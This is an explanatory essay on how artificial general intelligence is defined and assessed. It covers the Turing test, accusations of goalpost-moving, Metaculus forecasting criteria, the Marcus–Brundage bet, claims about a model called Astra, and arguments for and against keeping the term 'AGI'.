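The evidence about the Turing test is more mixed. GPT-4.5's score doubled from 36 to 73 per cent when it was given a character to play. Its underlying abilities hadn't changed, so the score depends heavily on something other than general ability. Jones and Bergen also found that judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a partner was human. They conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence. In 2024 they had already noted that style and social skill seemed to matter more than intelligence in the traditional sense.

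This is a good reason to give the Turing test less weight, but it does not show that the models that passed it are narrow. Deep Blue was obviously narrow, whereas GPT-4.5 can chat, write programs and discuss history. Calling GPT-4.5 a narrow system that happened to pass would assume an answer to the question in dispute. Segersven and Henttonen also think that people who make the usual objection, that the test only measures surface mimicry, underestimate how much competence a fluent conversation requires.

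A replacement standard is suspect if most people would fail it. Suppose a machine's pass on the earlier test raised the probability that it is general to 67 per cent, and a critic then demands a revolutionary scientific discovery. Suppose also that 5 per cent of general systems and 0.1 per cent of narrow ones could make one. If the machine fails, the probability falls only to about 66 per cent. Success would be impressive, but we would learn almost nothing from failure, because nearly every generally intelligent person would fail too.

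gus1365199 adds a sign of a good revision, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, kept adding circles to their model to fit observations they already had. On this view, a critic who discards one test should propose another and predict in advance how machines and people will do on it. The blogger cites Chollet's successive puzzle sets as an example of doing this properly, while a critic who only explains away each success resembles the Ptolemaic astronomers.

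### Whether there is a pattern

Most of the evidence that people systematically raise the standard for intelligence once machines meet it comes from quotations and a few famous cases. The quotations from Tesler and McCarthy are complaints from inside the field about how others reacted, and neither man measured how often this happened. Chess and the Turing test are famous partly because they drew such striking reactions. Nobody has listed all the tasks that people once took as signs of intelligence and checked how many lost that status after a machine succeeded.

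Scientific American reports a friend's suggestion that people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. This may well be true, but we can't test it. Someone from 1995 who spent a month with a current model instead of an hour might also notice its odd failures and revise their first impression, as many people have done.

The Turing test can also become harder or easier without any change to its rules. Finnish judges trusted slang as a sign of a human because they did not realise how well a model could use it. Once people learn this, they will look for something else, and the same model might fail. Jones and Bergen expect results to change quickly for this reason. If a machine passed in 2025 and failed in 2030, that would not show that the judges had acted in bad faith.

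Santoro and Monin's experiments are the best systematic evidence, but they support only part of the accusation. News about AI led people to put more emphasis on what machines lack, which could encourage them to add new requirements for intelligence. The experiments do not show that people abandon the old requirements. To test that, researchers would have to record what a large group of people would accept as general intelligence, wait for machines to achieve it, and ask the same people again.

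## Criteria fixed in advance, and proposals to drop the term

Critics who write down their criteria for AGI years in advance and keep to them avoid the charge of moving the goalposts. Forecasters have to set criteria anyway, because they cannot score a prediction about AGI without knowing what would make it true. Several lists of criteria now exist, and machines have met parts of them.

### Two forecasting questions

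In January 2020, Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, opened the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. It has four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. A stricter question, about the "first general AI system", has conditions that only some people need to be able to meet. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces those conditions.

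| | Easier question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90 per cent on sentences that take common sense to interpret; the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics | at least 75 per cent in every subject of a large question set, and 90 per cent on average |
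| Programming | none | 90 per cent of interview-level problems right with one answer each |
| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot |

In both cases a single system must meet every condition. It must be integrated enough to explain an exam answer or describe what it is doing in the game, so a developer could not meet the conditions just by packaging four specialist programs together.

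In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who later tested Astra, wrote that AI had met three of the four easier conditions, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the common-sense sentences, GPT-4 with the mathematics and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

The question is about one system, so three passes by three models do not satisfy it, although a newer model could probably manage all three. Some of the passes are also hard to confirm. The mathematics condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that, and developers rarely publish what they trained on. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), ended in March 2025 with the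 result "Ambiguous". Somebody therefore has to decide whether GPT-4.5's success in a university experiment can count in place of success in the contest, which it never entered.

The Atari condition has also become less useful. In 2020 it was a reasonable test of learning from limited practice, but a language model may have been trained on guides that describe every room in the game, so a pass would now be weaker evidence of learning. Developers have little commercial reason to test a flagship model on a game from the 1980s, so the question could stay open long after a machine can meet its conditions.

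The stricter question uses a question set known as MMLU, on which leading language models averaged more than 90 per cent in 2024. But the 75 per cent minimum applies to every subject, including virology, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it examined. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore still fall short. The model car is a much bigger obstacle, since a language model cannot assemble one without a robot and the skill to control it.

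Either Metaculus question can be resolved without a demonstration if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the conditions. Brockman's remark that "we're there" does not count, because he did not say that Astra met these conditions. If people disagree about the easier question, its author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. OpenAI and Microsoft also once relied on a small panel in their contract.

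The conditions have changed less than the name. Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2023), a repost, shows that by January 2023 Metaculus had replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in the easier question's title with "weakly general AI". The change came before GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so it was not a reaction to their success, and the original text already included the caveat that the bar was arguably rather low. Some people think even the stricter question is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a betting market with only a handful of traders, put the probability of this at 76 per cent. The market's creator worried that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still qualify.

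As models improved, forecasts for the two questions moved in opposite directions. Between late October 2025 and late July 2026, the median date for the easier question, which Anthony (2020) wrote, moved later, from 17 October 2027 to August 2028. The median for the stricter question moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. Forecasters may think that machines are getting more capable but that nobody will soon produce the particular evidence the easier question requires.

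### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The table follows the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
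| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| The most capable people | write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage loses, he gives 20,000 dollars to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives 2,000 dollars to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

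The two men anticipated some of the problems with the Metaculus questions. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has tried. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the outcome does not depend on advances in robotics.

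They still had to revise the list. They added that the obituaries must match those in the *New York Times*, a strange requirement for a task meant to be within reach of ordinary adults. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs whose background a computer can already check and suggested a pass mark of 20 papers out of 20. A panel of judges has broad discretion over the rest, including what counts as "Pulitzer-caliber".

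The bet is also much harder to win than "eight out of ten" suggests. The first two rows contain only six tasks, so a system must do at least two of the hardest four. Converting proofs may be achievable, since OpenAI says Astra helped to formalise its Navier–Stokes proof, but the system would still have to write prize-level books or screenplays, or make a Nobel-level discovery. Hardly any individual could do eight of these tasks. One reader commented that the three prize-level tasks were close to superintelligence.

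Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would show little, because most people would fail too. Marcus nevertheless cited the list when he replied to Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. According to an automated news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, he thought Astra met only one or two of the criteria. That is his own estimate, and the judges' decision is not due until after 2027.

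The video game task would leave much to a judge's discretion. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's small grid games very efficiently, but Marcus and Brundage wrote "almost any new video game". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) called it a genuine advance by multiple accounts. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

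#### A company that says its criteria have been met

The consultancy Forrester also wrote down its criteria in advance, in August 2025, but reached the opposite verdict. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Forrester expected AGI to develop in four stages, with the first between 2026 and 2030, and says Astra has now reached that first stage.

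Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, because Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which uses the standard of a well-educated adult, and then appealed to the ten tasks instead. He did switch between two published standards, but the ten tasks date from 2024, before Forrester published its own criteria, so he did not invent them in response to Astra.

A more serious problem with Forrester's verdict is that its definition requires autonomous action across domains, while its first stage requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". Many people would call a system like that narrow AI. Forrester also graded Astra itself. Tool-building was a clear pass, but learning passed "just barely" because it ends with the session, and collaboration was "the thin leg". Publishing the criteria early stopped Forrester from changing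 them afterwards, but it did not make them a good test of generality.

### The coffee test, the robot student and Astra

Older proposals often included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, tell jokes and grease a car. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree.

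These tests are easy to understand and hard to prepare for, because every kitchen is different and a degree takes years. But each test combines several abilities, so a failure can be hard to interpret. A machine might fail to make coffee because it cannot work out where the filters are or because it drops the jug. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If she is right, people lowered the bar for AGI in this case too.

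A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. It found no generally accepted empirical test, and many of the proposed tests had not been tried on Astra. The evidence it found was of very different kinds.

| Test | Evidence about Astra | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness | ARC Prize measured it |
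| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6 per cent | OpenAI reported it |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks in real software) | 59.3 per cent | OpenAI reported it |
| AutomationBench | 41.4 per cent | OpenAI reported it |
| Turing test | none directly | the Society relied on earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | none directly | the Society relied on earlier GPT models |

Earlier models' results make it plausible, but not certain, that a newer model would pass the Turing test. GPT-4.5's success depended on playing a character, and GPT-5, tested in a separate and longer experiment, did less well than GPT-4.5 had in the original. A newer model may therefore not seem more human, particularly if its developer has trained it mainly for office work.

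Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001. A machine passes if it creates something that its designers cannot explain from its design. That was a demanding standard for programs that people wrote line by line. But nobody can yet explain in detail how a language model produces a particular paragraph, so almost anything it writes might pass, whether or not it is original.

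The measured results are also mixed. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score of 18.1 per cent on AutomationBench, but on Agents' Last Exam the score rose only from 53.6 to 59.3 per cent, as Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans*. He also notes that OpenAI does not call Astra AGI on its launch page. None of the scores in the table comes from a robot, so they do not measure whether Astra could make coffee.

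### How wording changes the forecast

Small changes in a definition can move experts' predictions by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the median answers and how far they had moved since the previous survey, a year earlier:

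| What machines can do better and more cheaply | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues, whose report for the research organisation RAND was mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption in both questions, so deployment should not explain the gap. Perhaps respondents thought of separate exercises when asked about "every task", but of surgeons, bricklayers and everything those jobs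 involve when asked about "every occupation".

Over a year that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier, but the difference between the two wordings was much larger. Even with a single definition, AI Impacts' framing of the question could shift answers by 10 to 15 years. These responses are three years old, so they are weak evidence of what researchers expect today. They still show that a headline such as "experts predict AGI by 2047" can depend more on which question was asked than on facts about machines.

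Agreeing on a definition would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AI will reach a given level. Two colleagues who both define AGI as AI that can do "every task" can still disagree about whether current methods will get there, but they would at least know that this is what they are arguing about.

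### AGI as a contested concept

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that some disputes over words never end, because the words praise or criticise as well as describe. "Democracy" is a standard example. Two people may know every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether the country is democratic, because they value different things about democracy.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI shares several features of such concepts. Calling a machine intelligent is partly a judgement about which abilities matter, and more test results cannot settle that. The paper therefore proposes a procedure for assessing existing definitions rather than adding a new one. The first step in judging a claim about AGI is to identify the definition behind it, including which humans, tasks and conditions it assumes. The next is to score that definition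 on five criteria for how well it would work as a public standard. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change the definition.

As an example, the paper examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological tests or learning efficiency did not. Judging the claim by the economic definitions would require evidence that machines were replacing workers.

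The paper's sole author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that independent graders still need to try the procedure. The five criteria also reflect a view of what a public standard should do, which someone could reject. The audit is still useful. An audit of Brockman's claim about Astra would show that an executive of the company that built the model had offered no formal standard and named nobody to check the result. A government deciding whether to act on his claim would need to know this, even though it would not prove him wrong.

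#### Giving up AGI as a goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025). They argue that a shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that a vague goal makes it hard to tell good research from bad and hides the value judgements in deciding which abilities a machine should have. They want researchers to pursue a variety of more specific goals, and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. For example, a hospital, a school and a physics laboratory might each benefit from AI in ways that have little to do with matching a human mind.

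Their main target is AGI as a guiding goal, and someone could accept their argument while still using the word. Others object to the word itself. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI was little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when the term was spreading, regarded it as a pejorative, because it implied that anyone working on narrower problems was wasting their time. Some computer scientists avoid it because they think nobody can define or measure it, reports Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

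Even Sam Altman, whose company exists to build AGI, has dismissed "AGI" as not a very useful term, according to Buck's *Money for nothing* (2026). In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that it had become "a very sloppy term". The same month, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Both statements could be sincere, since he could find the term sloppy and still have his own meaning in mind, but readers of the blog post had no way of knowing which traditional understanding he meant.

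#### The case for a rough word

Vague words are often useful enough to keep. "Adult" has no exact boundary in ordinary speech, and a mature 17-year-old may seem more adult than an immature 20-year-old. Where the boundary matters, as in voting, the law sets an exact age. Similarly, "AGI" can indicate that a book or conference is about broadly capable machines rather than chess programs, even if people who use the term disagree about which machines qualify.

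Dropping the term might not achieve much either, because a new name would not settle which tasks to test. "Superintelligence", "powerful AI" and "superhuman adaptable intelligence" all leave important choices open, and politicians have already stretched "superintelligence" to cover ordinary software. Mitchell points out that some founders of AI wanted to call their field "complex information processing". Scientific American speculates, though, that a similarly dull name for AGI might make people slower to treat machines as human or to fear an AI apocalypse.

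A loosely defined term is hardest to defend when money or legal duties depend on it. Some government policies already refer to AGI, and Pei Wang, who was part of the discussion that produced the term, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all of its definitions. Legislators can avoid the problem by specifying the ability or amount of computing that triggers a duty, just as voting law specifies an age. Metaculus' easier question shows that this approach can work. Members could keep forecasting after its title changed from "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI", because they were predicting whether a machine would meet four written conditions.
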